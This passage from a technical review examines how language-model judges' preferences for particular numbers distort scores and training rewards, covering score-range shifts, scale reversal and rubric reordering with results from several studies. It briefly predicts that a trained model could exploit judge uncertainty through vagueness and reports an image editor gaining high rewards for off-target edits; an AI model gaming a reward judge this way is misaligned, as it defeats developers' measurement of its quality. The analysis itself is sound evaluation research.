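The prior doesn't change the order, but it changes the middling text's reward from negative to positive, so training makes such a response more likely instead of slightly less likely.

A model could also learn to exploit the judge's uncertainty. With this prior, a mediocre response gets a higher reward if the judge is unsure about it than if the judge is certain it is a 3. That would reward vagueness in responses that deserve less than a 4. This prediction follows from the formula, but none of the training studies described here tested it.

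Su and colleagues standardise rewards over a whole training batch, which mixes responses to different prompts. A prior can then also raise or lower most of the rewards for one prompt relative to another, just because one subject is harder for the judge to assess.

#### Scores that are nearly equal

A very strong prior can leave a whole group with almost the same score from the judge. If that score is the only component of the reward, standardising enlarges the remaining differences, including any that are only noise. If another component has larger differences, the judge's contribution stays small.

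*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) analyzes a reward that combines a judge's score for a piece of reasoning with the success of the plan built on it. It proves that if the judge gives every response in a group the same score, the expected reward ranks the responses exactly by their chance of success, so the judge has no effect on the ranking. A judge whose scores are nearly constant has almost no effect.

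*UniWorld-V2* relies on the judge alone, so its problem is amplified noise. For an easy instruction such as "change the car to red", all 12 edited images in a group may succeed, and the differences between their scores mean little. The researchers discard a group if its mean reward is above 0.9 and its spread is below 0.05. In one test, this raised the benchmark score only from 7.74 to 7.76.

The filter's cut-off is fixed at 0.9, so a judge's bias towards one digit can change which groups are removed. If the evidence for every image in a group is 70% for 5 and 30% for 4, the mean reward is 0.94 and the filter removes the group. If the judge has a fourfold bias towards 4, the mean falls to 0.87 and the group stays in the training data.

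Another approach avoids absolute scores. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) describes Pref-GRPO, in which a judge compares every pair of images in a group and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In the example with three texts, correct comparisons would give rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, so the middling text's standardised reward would be 0. The drawback is the number of comparisons, which is 66 for a group of 12 images, or 132 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

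### Rewards from "True" and "Yes"

A judge can also avoid digits. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) did this for robots in *TOPReward*, partly because they considered language models unreliable at producing numbers. They showed a vision-language model the video of a robot up to a certain moment, followed by a statement that the robot completes a given task. The reward was the log probability that the next token is "True".

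The test measured the rank correlation between the reward and the order of the frames in videos of successful attempts, where the reward should rise over time. The baseline method involves showing the model shuffled frames and asking for a progress figure for each. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the correlation was 0.94 on a new benchmark, compared with 0.32 for the baseline, and 0.87 on a collection of 33 robot datasets, compared with 0.22. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the correlation on that collection was 0.43, lower than the baseline's 0.57.

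The improvement doesn't show how much harm number priors did, because the methods also differ in whether the model sees the frames in order and whether it has to produce a long, correctly formatted answer. For Molmo2-8B, the numerical method had a correlation of exactly zero on most datasets, which looks more like a failure to do the task than a preference for certain numbers.

#### A token prior without digits

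"True" and "Yes" have priors too, but their effects are easier to control because there are only two possible answers. Any two distributions over two answers are in likelihood-ratio order, so a shared prior cannot reverse their ranking.

The prior can still change the spacing between rewards. Suppose the evidence alone would give "Yes" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for three responses. If the prior multiplies the odds of "Yes" by four, the probabilities become 0.50, 0.80 and 0.94. The gaps between them, which were both 0.30, are now 0.30 and 0.14.

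The log-odds don't have this problem:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}=\log\frac{e(\text{Yes})}{e(\text{No})}+b(\text{Yes})-b(\text{No})$$

A shared token prior adds the same amount to every response's log-odds, so subtracting the group mean removes it. A developer who standardises log-odds rather than probabilities can therefore remove the prior without measuring it.

Chen and colleagues do something similar to detect whether a robot succeeded. They take the difference between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False", then subtract its average over the first three moments of the video from its average over the last three. This cancels any constant preference for "True". They then add a score from a Yes/No question about the whole video. With Qwen3-VL-32B, a successful attempt outscored a failed one 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for a model trained to recognise success.

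The basic reward, $\log P(\text{True})$, is harder to interpret because "True" shares probability with every other token in the vocabulary. For successful videos with the correct task description, the reward averaged -1.68, or a probability of about 19%. With the wrong description, it averaged -5.04, or about 0.6%. The reward separates correct from wrong descriptions well, but a threshold at 50% would reject a typical successful video.

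The choice of words and format also matters. Chen and colleagues picked "True" because its average probability differed most between successful and failed attempts. Qwen3-VL-8B's correlation fell from 0.945 to 0.500 when they put the same prompt into a chat template, which adds the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply. The template must have altered how strongly the probability of "True" responds to the video, because a fixed preference for or against "True" would leave the order of the rewards unchanged.

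#### What a yes/no answer leaves out

Whether a robot has finished a task is naturally a yes/no question, but the quality of an image or essay is a matter of degree. In the *UniWorld-V2* comparison, the probability of "Yes" matched human judgments 67.0% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the expected score. If the test had 194 pairs, that is a difference of 15 pairs.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses a checklist to give partial credit. A model breaks an instruction into separate requirements, a checker answers yes or no for each, and the reward is the share of requirements met. A response that meets two of three requirements gets 0.67 instead of 0. If the checker favours "Yes", it will pass too many borderline requirements, and responses with many of them will gain the most.

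When a reference answer exists, a developer can compute a reward without asking a model for a verdict. *RLPR* (2025) has a model reason about a question and then rewards it according to the average probability it gives to the tokens of the reference answer. Averaging the probabilities instead of multiplying them limits the influence of any one token. If the first of three tokens has a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.01, and the others have 0.7 and 0.9, the product is five times as large, but the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55.

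This reward favours the reference's wording, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, notes that they give correct paraphrases too little credit. The review also separates a checker's mistakes from faults in what developers ask it to check, since a better checker can fix only the mistakes. A number prior is a checker's mistake, so rewriting a vague rubric won't necessarily remove it.

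### The missing training experiment

No one measured how a number prior affected the trained model in these training runs, and there may be no published experiment on this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists the effect of an AI judge's bias on later learning among the key questions about AI feedback. Asato and colleagues tested their correction only on evaluation tasks.

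Lee and colleagues trained two models that differed only in how well the AI labels matched human preferences, and people preferred the one with the better labels. This confirms that labelling errors matter, but it doesn't show that number priors cause them.

*UniWorld-V2* compared judges of different sizes. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the image editor learned to get high rewards for images that strayed from the original, and the variance of the rewards collapsed early in training. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, the variance stayed high. A strong number prior could cause the collapse, but so could a small judge's inability to tell good edits from bad ones.

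Chen and colleagues used their "True" reward to decide which parts of human demonstrations a robot should imitate most closely. Over six tasks with ten attempts each, the robot's total score rose from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60. They compared this only with ordinary imitation, not with a reward based on numerical scores.

A direct test would be fairly simple with an open-weight judge. Researchers could train the same model several times, adding a known bias to the judge's score logits in only some of the runs. People would then have to compare the resulting models, because the judge's own scores would contain the bias under test.

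## What happens when the score range changes

A researcher can look for a number prior without any human scores by changing the score range. The text, the criteria and the judge model stay the same, and only the lowest and highest permitted scores change. To compare the results, the researcher converts each raw score $s$ on a range from $a$ to $b$ to a common scale:

$$s_{100}=100\;\frac{s-a}{b-a}$$

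On a 0–100 scale, a 4 from a 1–5 scale becomes 75, and so does a 3 from a 0–4 scale. A judge that used only the meaning of the scale would give a text the same converted score whichever range it used.

A number prior breaks this pattern because it stays with the number while the number's meaning changes. Suppose the evidence in a text is split evenly between the third and fourth of five levels, and the judge favours the number 4 fourfold:

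| Range | Third and fourth levels | Their probabilities | Expected score | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0–4 | 2 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 62.5 |
| 1–5 | 3 and 4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 3.8 | 70.0 |
| 2–6 | 4 and 5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 4.2 | 55.0 |
| 3–7 | 5 and 6 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 5.5 | 62.5 |

Rounding can also change the converted score. If a text deserves 88 out of 100, a judge that rounds to whole numbers gives it a 4 on a 0–5 scale, which converts to 80, and a 9 on a 0–10 scale, which converts to 90. The conversion also magnifies small differences on narrow ranges. A score 0.2 below the maximum converts to 98 on a 0–10 scale but to 80 on a range from 6.2 to 7.2. Some judges also give a different score when they repeat a judgement, so *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, a study of reversed scales, uses repeated judgements on an unchanged scale as its baseline.

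### Shifting a five-point scale

Fujinuma's experiment avoids the rounding problem because all four of its ranges have five whole-number levels. The table shows the Spearman correlation between judge scores and human ratings of the SummEval summaries on three qualities. Consistency here means factual agreement with the article.

| Judge model | Quality | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
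| Llama-3.1-8B | Coherence | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| | Relevance | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.360 | 0.421 |
| | Consistency | 0.411 | 0.487 | 0.431 | 0.484 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Coherence | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| | Relevance | 0.296 | 0.347 | 0.398 | 0.441 |
| | Consistency | 0.392 | 0.479 | 0.435 | 0.414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Coherence | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |
| | Relevance | 0.496 | 0.500 | 0.380 | 0.375 |
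| | Consistency | 0.443 | 0.417 | 0.176 | 0.204 |

Many of these differences are far larger than the margins of error, which are mostly between 0.02 and 0.05. The 1–5 range gave the highest correlation in five of the nine rows, and 3–7 did in three. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest judge, was not the most stable. It did much worse on 2–6 and 3–7 than on the two lower ranges for every quality it rated.

Llama's coherence scores fit the number-prior explanation well, since their correlation with human scores was lowest on 2–6, where the model gave most summaries a 4. Qwen2.5-7B's scores fit it less well. The model favoured 2 on both 0–4 and 2–6, yet its coherence scores agreed better with human scores on 2–6. How much a favoured number lowers the correlation depends on which texts get a different score.

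On the 3–7 range, Qwen2.5-14B gave 66 of the 1,440 summaries a coherence score below 3, as if it were still using a more familiar scale. Fujinuma counted these scores as 3s. Such out-of-range scores can't explain the model's poor results on the 2–6 range, where only one score was below 2.

The effect almost disappeared on the model responses in BiGGen Bench. Across the four ranges, Llama-3.1-8B's correlations ran only from 0.336 to 0.361 and Qwen2.5-14B's from 0.489 to 0.517, differences within the margins of error. Shifting the score range can therefore greatly lower the same judge's correlations on one dataset without measurably changing them on another.

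### Thirteen scales

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test of this kind, covering thirteen scales, eight benchmarks and seventeen judges. In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini scored its own answers to 2,284 questions and tasks from six benchmarks. The prompt asked for one number between the scale's two limits. It had no rubric and didn't require whole numbers.

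Compared with the 0–5 scale, 14.2% of the converted scores on the other twelve scales moved by more than 10 points out of 100, and 5.7% moved by more than 20. The table gives the share for a selection of scales, along with the average score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests:

| Scale | Scores that moved by more than 10 points | Average on Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 to 5 | (reference) | 97.4 |
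| 0 to 10 | 9.6% | 93.3 |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% | 93.3 |
| -5 to 5 | 11.3% | 97.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% | 94.9 |
| 3 to 15 | 15.7% | 94.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% | 88.3 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% | 89.9 |

Almost a tenth of the scores moved even with the ordinary 0–10 scale. Rounding to whole numbers can't explain this, because it never separates a 0–5 score from a 0–10 score by more than 10 points. Variation between runs might explain some of it. Kim and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it, and they don't report how often GPT-5-mini's scores changed when the scale stayed the same. The 14.2% therefore includes an unknown amount of noise.

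On tasks that call for judgement, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. A bias toward certain numbers would produce such a difference, since it has little effect when a judge is sure that an answer is right or wrong.

However, the gap depends heavily on how the researchers grouped the benchmarks. IFEval, which tests whether a response follows instructions such as a minimum length, was the most sensitive at 26.0%. They counted it as a judgement task, although a program can check most of its instructions. Moving it to the other group would narrow the gap to 17.9% against 14.6%. Arena-Hard, which clearly calls for judgement, averaged only 9.9%, less than AIME's competition maths problems.

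The language of the judge's prompt also affected the scores. On the 0.74–1.48 range, 28.8% of the Arena-Hard scores moved by more than 10 points with an English prompt, and 53.8% with a Korean one. Across four benchmarks, GPT-5-mini gave the top score of 1.48 in 33.9% of cases in English, 14.3% in Chinese and 38.7% in Japanese. The permitted numbers were the same in every language, so the preference among them must depend on the surrounding text, as it did in Coronado-Blázquez's random-number tests.

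### Why some ranges fail

The largest failures came in a follow-up test of the limits themselves, which used the 0–100 scale as its reference. Each row shows GPT-5-mini's most common raw score and the value it converts to:

| Range | Most common score | Share of answers | Converted value | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.74 to 15.74 | 15.74 | 42.0% | 100 | 9.6% |
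| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |
| 3.33 to 4.07 | 4.07 | 38.9% | 100 | 12.4% |
| 6 to 7 | 7 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |

GPT-5-mini mostly gave a 7 on both the 6–7 and 6.2–7.2 ranges. A 7 is full marks on the first range but only 80 out of 100 on the second. The model was apparently biased toward the number 7 itself, even when the maximum was slightly higher. Such a bias distorts scores less on a wider range, which helps explain why widening the 0.74–1.48 range made the scores more stable.

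A maximum that isn't a round number does not cause failure on its own, since 2.04 and 4.07 worked well. A preference for whole numbers doesn't explain every case either, because the judge's most common score between 3.7 and 4.7 was 4.6 rather than 4, the only whole number in that range. Both failing ranges have limits with one decimal place, whereas the maxima of the stable irregular ranges in the table have two. Perhaps a judge copies a peculiar number like 4.07 from the prompt when giving full marks, while 7.2 looks like an ordinary score on a 0–10 scale. This is only a guess, and Kim and colleagues describe the mechanism as unclear.

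Part of the 59.2% for the 3.7–4.7 range is probably due to a rounding error. A 4.6 converts to exactly 90, which is 10 points below full marks and should not count as a difference of *more* than 10. But in standard floating-point arithmetic, 4.6 minus 3.7 comes out slightly below 0.9, so a program without a tolerance would count it. The results suggest that this happened, because GPT-5-mini gave a 4.6 to 752 answers, but only about 657 of all 2,284 scores on this range were within 10 points of the matching 0–5 score. The 81.5% for 6.2–7.2 doesn't have this problem, because a 7.0 is 20 points below full marks.

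### Two changes to the prompt

Kim and colleagues tested two ways to make the scores more stable. The first lists every permitted score, for example 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The second tells the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and values in between to partly correct ones. The table shows the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 range that differed from the 0–5 score by more than 10 points:

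| Benchmark | Range only | List of scores | Explicit maximum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard (user requests) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

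The explicit maximum helped on all six benchmarks and all three ranges tested. It worked best where "fully correct" has a clear meaning. On Arena-Hard, most scores still changed with the range, because few answers to an open-ended request are perfect.

The list of scores is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it. It has eleven values, the same number as a whole-number scale from 0 to 10. On Arena-Hard, only 6.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points with the 0–10 scale, compared with 93.7% with the 6.2–7.2 scale and the list. GPT-5-mini gave the top score of 7.2 to only 3.0% of the responses, even though 7.2 was on the list. Rounding and confusion about the permitted scores can't explain this, so the numbers themselves must affect the scoring.

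It is harder to tell whether the judge is biased toward the token "7" or treats 7 as it would on a 0–10 scale, where it means good but not outstanding work. Stating the maximum explicitly works, which supports the second explanation at least in part, because the instruction changes what 7.2 means without making the number more familiar.

Both remedies are meant to reproduce the 0–5 scores, and the test doesn't show that they make the scores more accurate. A developer who is free to choose the range can use 0–5 without either remedy.

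### Which judges are most affected

Kim and colleagues compared judges on GPQA and AIME, where they could check which answers were correct. They measured how often a correct answer outscored a wrong one, counting ties as half, and how many scores moved by more than 10 points between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales.

Better judges usually gave more stable scores when the score range changed, but there were large exceptions. GPT-5.4 ranked correct answers above wrong ones 93.4% of the time, and 12.7% of its scores moved. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 69.6% and 99.1%. But Llama-3.1-70B ranked correct answers higher 88.8% of the time, and 94.0% of its scores moved. Qwen3-8B was less accurate, at 84.1%, yet only 15.7% of its scores moved.

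In some model families, larger models' scores moved less. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS family, the share of scores that moved fell from 51.1% with 20 billion parameters to 16.7% with 120 billion. In the Qwen3 family, the share rose slightly, from 15.7% with 8 billion parameters to 21.0% with 32 billion.

Llama-3.1-8B's converted scores changed by an average of 56.5 points, which is too much to be explained by a mild bias toward some numbers over their neighbours. The judge may have applied the wrong range. For example, if it used 1 as full marks, as on a scale from 0 to 1, a perfect answer would convert to only 35.

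GPT-5-mini judged eight models on MATH-500 and Arena-Hard using six scales, and it ranked them in the same order every time, even though the average Arena-Hard score fell by 9.8 points on the 0.74–1.48 range. Comparing scores from different scales can give the wrong ranking. GPT-OSS-120B's 91.1 on the 0–5 scale looks better than GPT-5-mini's 89.2 on 0.74–1.48, but GPT-5-mini scored higher whenever both were judged on the same scale.

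### Ordinary scales and recent models

Recent models are fairly stable on scales that people are more likely to choose than 6.2 to 7.2. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. They used scales of 1 to 7, -3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. With all scores converted to the 1 to 7 scale, changing the scale moved a judge's average score by only 0.06 points for sentiment and 0.19 for toxicity.

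The largest change was 0.93 points, mainly because of the -3 to 3 scale. Without that scale, the average change for toxicity was 0.07 points and the largest was 0.29. The -3 to 3 scale has seven levels, like the 1–7 scale, so rounding isn't the cause. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges read 0 as "neutral". A harmless sentence should get a -3 for toxicity, and a judge that gives it a 0 places it halfway up the scale.

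Their results support this explanation over a preference for the token "0". Such a preference should also distort the sentiment ratings, but the average sentiment error was almost the same on the -3 to 3 scale, where 0 does mean neutral, as on the 1 to 7 scale (0.42 and 0.41 points). Longer prompts that explained the scores also reduced the problem with toxicity.

The average error was slightly lower on the finer scales, 0–1 and 0–100 (0.44 points), than on the two seven-point scales (0.55 points). Part of this difference arises because the human scores were averages over 10 or 15 people, so even a perfect judge limited to whole numbers would usually be slightly off.

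Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, allowed fractions on every scale, which largely removes this advantage. Six judges and twelve graduate students scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The study measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which is 1 only if two sets of scores are identical and, unlike rank correlation, falls if one set is consistently higher. Agreement between the average judge and the average person was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

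The human raters also rescored the items on each scale, so those figures don't isolate the judges' behaviour. The six male raters agreed with each other less on 0–10 (intraclass correlation 0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904), so some of the drop on 0–10 may come from the human scores.

Comparing each judge with itself across score ranges avoids this problem. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (2024) calls this inter-scale consistency. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that it was high for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, averaging about 0.94, and lower for open-ended chatbot answers, where Mistral-7B's was only 0.479. They sampled the scores at temperature 1, so random variation also lowers these values.

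### Choosing the range as a remedy

If the range affects a judge's accuracy, developers can choose the one that works best. Sato and colleagues tested this with the four aligned models that had favoured 8 on the 0–9 scale. Their results for English grammar corrections were:

| Judge model | Kurtosis, 1–5 | Kurtosis, 0–9 | Kurtosis, 1–100 | Correlation, 1–5 | Correlation, 0–9 | Correlation, 1–100 |
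|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-7B | -0.58 | 1.03 | 5.38 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.95 | 8.49 | 12.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 3.51 | 2.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.13 | 2.20 | 4.63 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The 1–5 range had the lowest kurtosis for all four judges, but Qwen's scores agreed most closely with people's on 0–9. In English–German translation, Llama also did best on 0–9, while Gemma did best on 1–100, where its correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.14.

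Sato and colleagues prefer changing the range to the two other remedies they tried. Raising the temperature spread out the scores but did not improve the correlation over the models' default temperatures. Reweighting the scores to match a target distribution usually reduced the clustering too, but it sometimes made the correlation much worse. Changing the range also adds no computation when the judge runs, and it works with models whose probabilities aren't available.

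Researchers changed the score range because a new one might leave out the favoured number. A judge can't give an 8 on a 1–5 scale, but it can still favour another number. In translation, the kurtosis of Gemma's scores fell from 128.17 on a 0–9 scale to 71.79 on a 1–5 scale, which is still extremely high. The fall is also hard to interpret, because a shorter range leaves less room for the rare, distant scores that raise kurtosis.

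Earlier results from Stureborg and colleagues suggest that the best range also depends on how a researcher reads the score. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, the average Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.339 on 1–5, 0.428 on 1–10 and 0.383 on 1–100. Both wider ranges did better than 1–5, although Sato and colleagues cite this study as evidence that wider ranges reduce accuracy.

When Stureborg and colleagues averaged ten sampled scores instead of using one, the correlations were 0.397, 0.389 and 0.379, and the advantage of 1–10 disappeared. Averaging produces fractional scores, which a five-point scale lacks, so much of the original difference probably came from tied scores rather than from a preference for certain numbers. The higher temperature used for sampling may also have contributed.

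No range is best across these studies, and Dai and Wang's work on confidence reports favours another, 0–20. Sato and colleagues call range adjustment a heuristic and recommend choosing the range on validation data, meaning human-scored texts kept out of the final test. In their own comparison, however, they pick the best of three ranges using the same texts on which they report results, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new texts.

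## What happens when scores are reversed, reordered or renamed

Moving a scale up or down still leaves the best texts with the highest number. A stricter test reverses the scale, so that "5 = excellent" becomes "1 = excellent" while the criteria stay the same. To see whether the judge model has followed the change, the researcher maps the reversed score $s$ back to the standard scale:

$$\tilde s=s_{\min}+s_{\max}-s$$

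On a scale from 1 to 5 this is $6-s$, so a 2 under the reversed rubric counts as a 4.

### Measuring the effect of reversal

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim and colleagues had each judge score every response three times: twice with the standard rubric and once with the reversed one. The judges wrote their reasoning first and ran at temperature 0. $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the share of responses that got the same score in both standard runs. $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the share whose first standard score matched the mapped-back reversed score. The difference is the reversal deficit:

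$$\Delta=A_{\text{floor}}-A_{\text{flip}}$$

The subtraction allows for ordinary variation between runs. Three of the results on the SummEval summaries show why it matters:

| Judge model | Agreement, same rubric twice | Agreement, standard and reversed | Deficit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |

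Gemma-4-31B's and gpt-5.4's scores under the original and reversed rubrics agree about equally often. But Gemma almost always repeats its scores when the rubric stays the same, so nearly all of its disagreement comes from the reversal. gpt-5.4 changes 14% of its scores even when the rubric stays the same, and reversal adds only about four percentage points.

The baseline uses only the standard rubric, so the deficit could also arise if reversing the rubric made scores noisier. A second reversed run, for gpt-4o-mini on a subset of SummEval, showed that added noise explains little of the deficit. The judge repeated 90.2% of its standard scores and 86.6% of its reversed scores, but its scores agreed across directions only 65.0% of the time. Using the average of the two repeat rates as the baseline lowers the deficit from 25.2 to 23.4 percentage points.

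### Seven judges on five benchmarks

The full results cover two benchmarks with human ratings, SummEval and BiGGen Bench, and three with labels showing which of two responses is better. MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale, which makes exact matches harder to achieve, so its deficits aren't comparable with those on the other benchmarks.

| Judge model | SummEval | BiGGen Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
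|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

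Of the 35 deficits, 34 are positive and 30 exceed 0.02, the threshold Kim and colleagues use for practical importance. For 25 of those 30, the 95% confidence interval is entirely above zero. Some of the smallest deficits are based on very little data. The agreement rates of gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.4 on JudgeBench and RewardBench are all multiples of 1/60, which suggests samples of 60 responses. If so, a deficit of 0.017 amounts to a difference of one response.

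Larger judges were not reliably less affected by reversal. Qwen3.5-122B had a larger deficit than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks. Reversal also changed some rankings of the evaluated systems. On BiGGen Bench, which compares four systems, the winner depended on the direction of the scale for two of the seven judges.

On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, which a judge can check against the article, and their largest on coherence or relevance. A number prior would produce this pattern, because it has more influence when the judge is unsure. But the seventh judge, gpt-5.4, had its largest deficit on consistency. On BiGGen Bench, safety was the second most affected capability, although its criteria are fairly explicit.

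### Why the deficit is not a pure number prior

People almost always use higher numbers for better things, and a judge can fail the reversal test by falling back on that convention. Individual scores can distinguish this failure from a bias toward one number. A judge with a strong prior for 4 gives 4s to both excellent and terrible responses. A judge that follows the usual convention gives the excellent response a 5 and the terrible one a 1, when the reversed scale calls for the opposite. The deficit doesn't distinguish between the two failures because it counts only exact matches.

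Models have difficulty overriding such conventions. In one kind of test, the prompt contains examples with swapped labels, such as positive reviews labeled "negative". Large models followed the swapped labels in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), but small ones did not. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), instruction tuning weakened this ability, and further training with arbitrary symbols as labels partly restored it. The small models in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) matched the swapped labels on about 52% of film reviews, which is close to chance.

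Kim and colleagues' four open-weight judges must rarely have scored backwards, however. If they had done so often, their agreement with people would have fallen sharply under the reversed rubric, but their Kendall correlation with human ratings differed by less than 0.01 between two standard runs and two reversed runs. The judges could still have a milder bias, such as a tendency to avoid giving an excellent response the lowest number, which would look much like a prior against the number 1.

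The test also misses some number priors completely. Let $b(y)$ again be the prior's bias on the number $y$. A response at level $q$ of the standard scale has the number $q$ under one rubric and $s_{\min}+s_{\max}-q$ under the other. Reversal therefore changes the bias on that level by

$$b(s_{\min}+s_{\max}-q)-b(q)$$

The difference between the original and reversed runs is zero at every level if the judge's prior over the numbers is symmetric around the midpoint. Suppose the evidence is split evenly between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and the judge favours the number 3 fourfold. Once the reversed scores are converted back, both runs give an expected score of 3.2 instead of 3.5, so they agree but share the same error.

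Two features of the prompts may also add to the deficit. In BiGGen Bench, each score has its own line in the rubric. Kim and colleagues reverse the scale by swapping the descriptions, which moves the best description from the last line to the first. A judge that tends to pick the last line regardless of its content will then give the same response conflicting ratings under the two versions. The standard prompts also reserve a 5 for responses with hardly any flaws, and the reversed prompt contradicts itself unless this instruction is reversed too. Kim and colleagues describe the two versions as identical apart from the scale but print only the standard one.

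Finally, some judges follow rubrics poorly even when nobody renumbers them. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the criterion for 1,000 medical conversations and asked a Qwen2.5-7B judge whether the response met it. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of Llama's. The researchers expect every verdict to change, which is too strict if a response can fail both versions, for example by not mentioning a drug that one version recommends and the other warns against. The rates are still low, and the judge did little better when the researchers reversed the response instead, changing its verdict in 37.7% of pairs.

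### Averaging both directions

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose averaging the standard score with the reversed score after mapping the latter back to the standard scale, which takes one extra run. Compared with a single standard run, this raised the correlation with human ratings of individual responses in 13 of 14 settings, by 0.003 to 0.040. On the three benchmarks that compare responses, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 settings and fell in two.

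This average fully cancels a number prior only if the errors in the two runs are equal in size and opposite in direction. Suppose again that the evidence is split evenly between 3 and 4, but the judge gives the number 4 four times the weight of any other number. The standard run gives an expected score of 3.8. In the reversed run, the number 4 belongs to a level that the evidence rules out, so the mapped-back score is the correct 3.5. The average is 3.65, which removes only half of the error.

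Averaging any two runs can help, because it reduces noise and produces half points that break ties. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the mixed average with averages of two runs in the same direction, using the four open-weight judges:

| Comparison | Mixed average clearly better | Clearly worse | Unclear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With two standard runs | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| With two reversed runs | 0 | 0 | 20 |

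On the two benchmarks with human ratings, averaging alone seems to account for the whole gain. The mixed average beat the average of two standard runs in only one of eight settings, by 0.003, and was clearly worse in two, both with Gemma as the judge.

The four clear improvements were on the other benchmarks, and three of them were Gemma's. The largest was on RewardBench, where the mixed average beat two standard runs by 2.84 percentage points. Two reversed runs beat the standard runs by nearly as much, about 2.65 points. The reversed rubric therefore worked better for Gemma on this benchmark, and there is little sign that opposite biases cancelled.

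### Rubric order and score names

Reversal changes which number belongs to which description. Li and colleagues left that pairing alone and changed the order of the lines or the names of the scores. Their standard rubric runs from 1 to 5. They also listed it from 5 to 1 or in random order, and replaced the digits with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v. The table gives the share of scores on BiGGen Bench that changed:

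| Judge model | 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |

These shares include ordinary variation between runs, which Li and colleagues did not measure and which may be large. Kim and colleagues' judges, also at temperature 0, changed between 3% and 19% of their BiGGen Bench scores across runs of an identical prompt. Much of the 16.5% to 20% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 with renamed scores could therefore be noise, though Qwen3-8B's 46.2% is harder to attribute to it.

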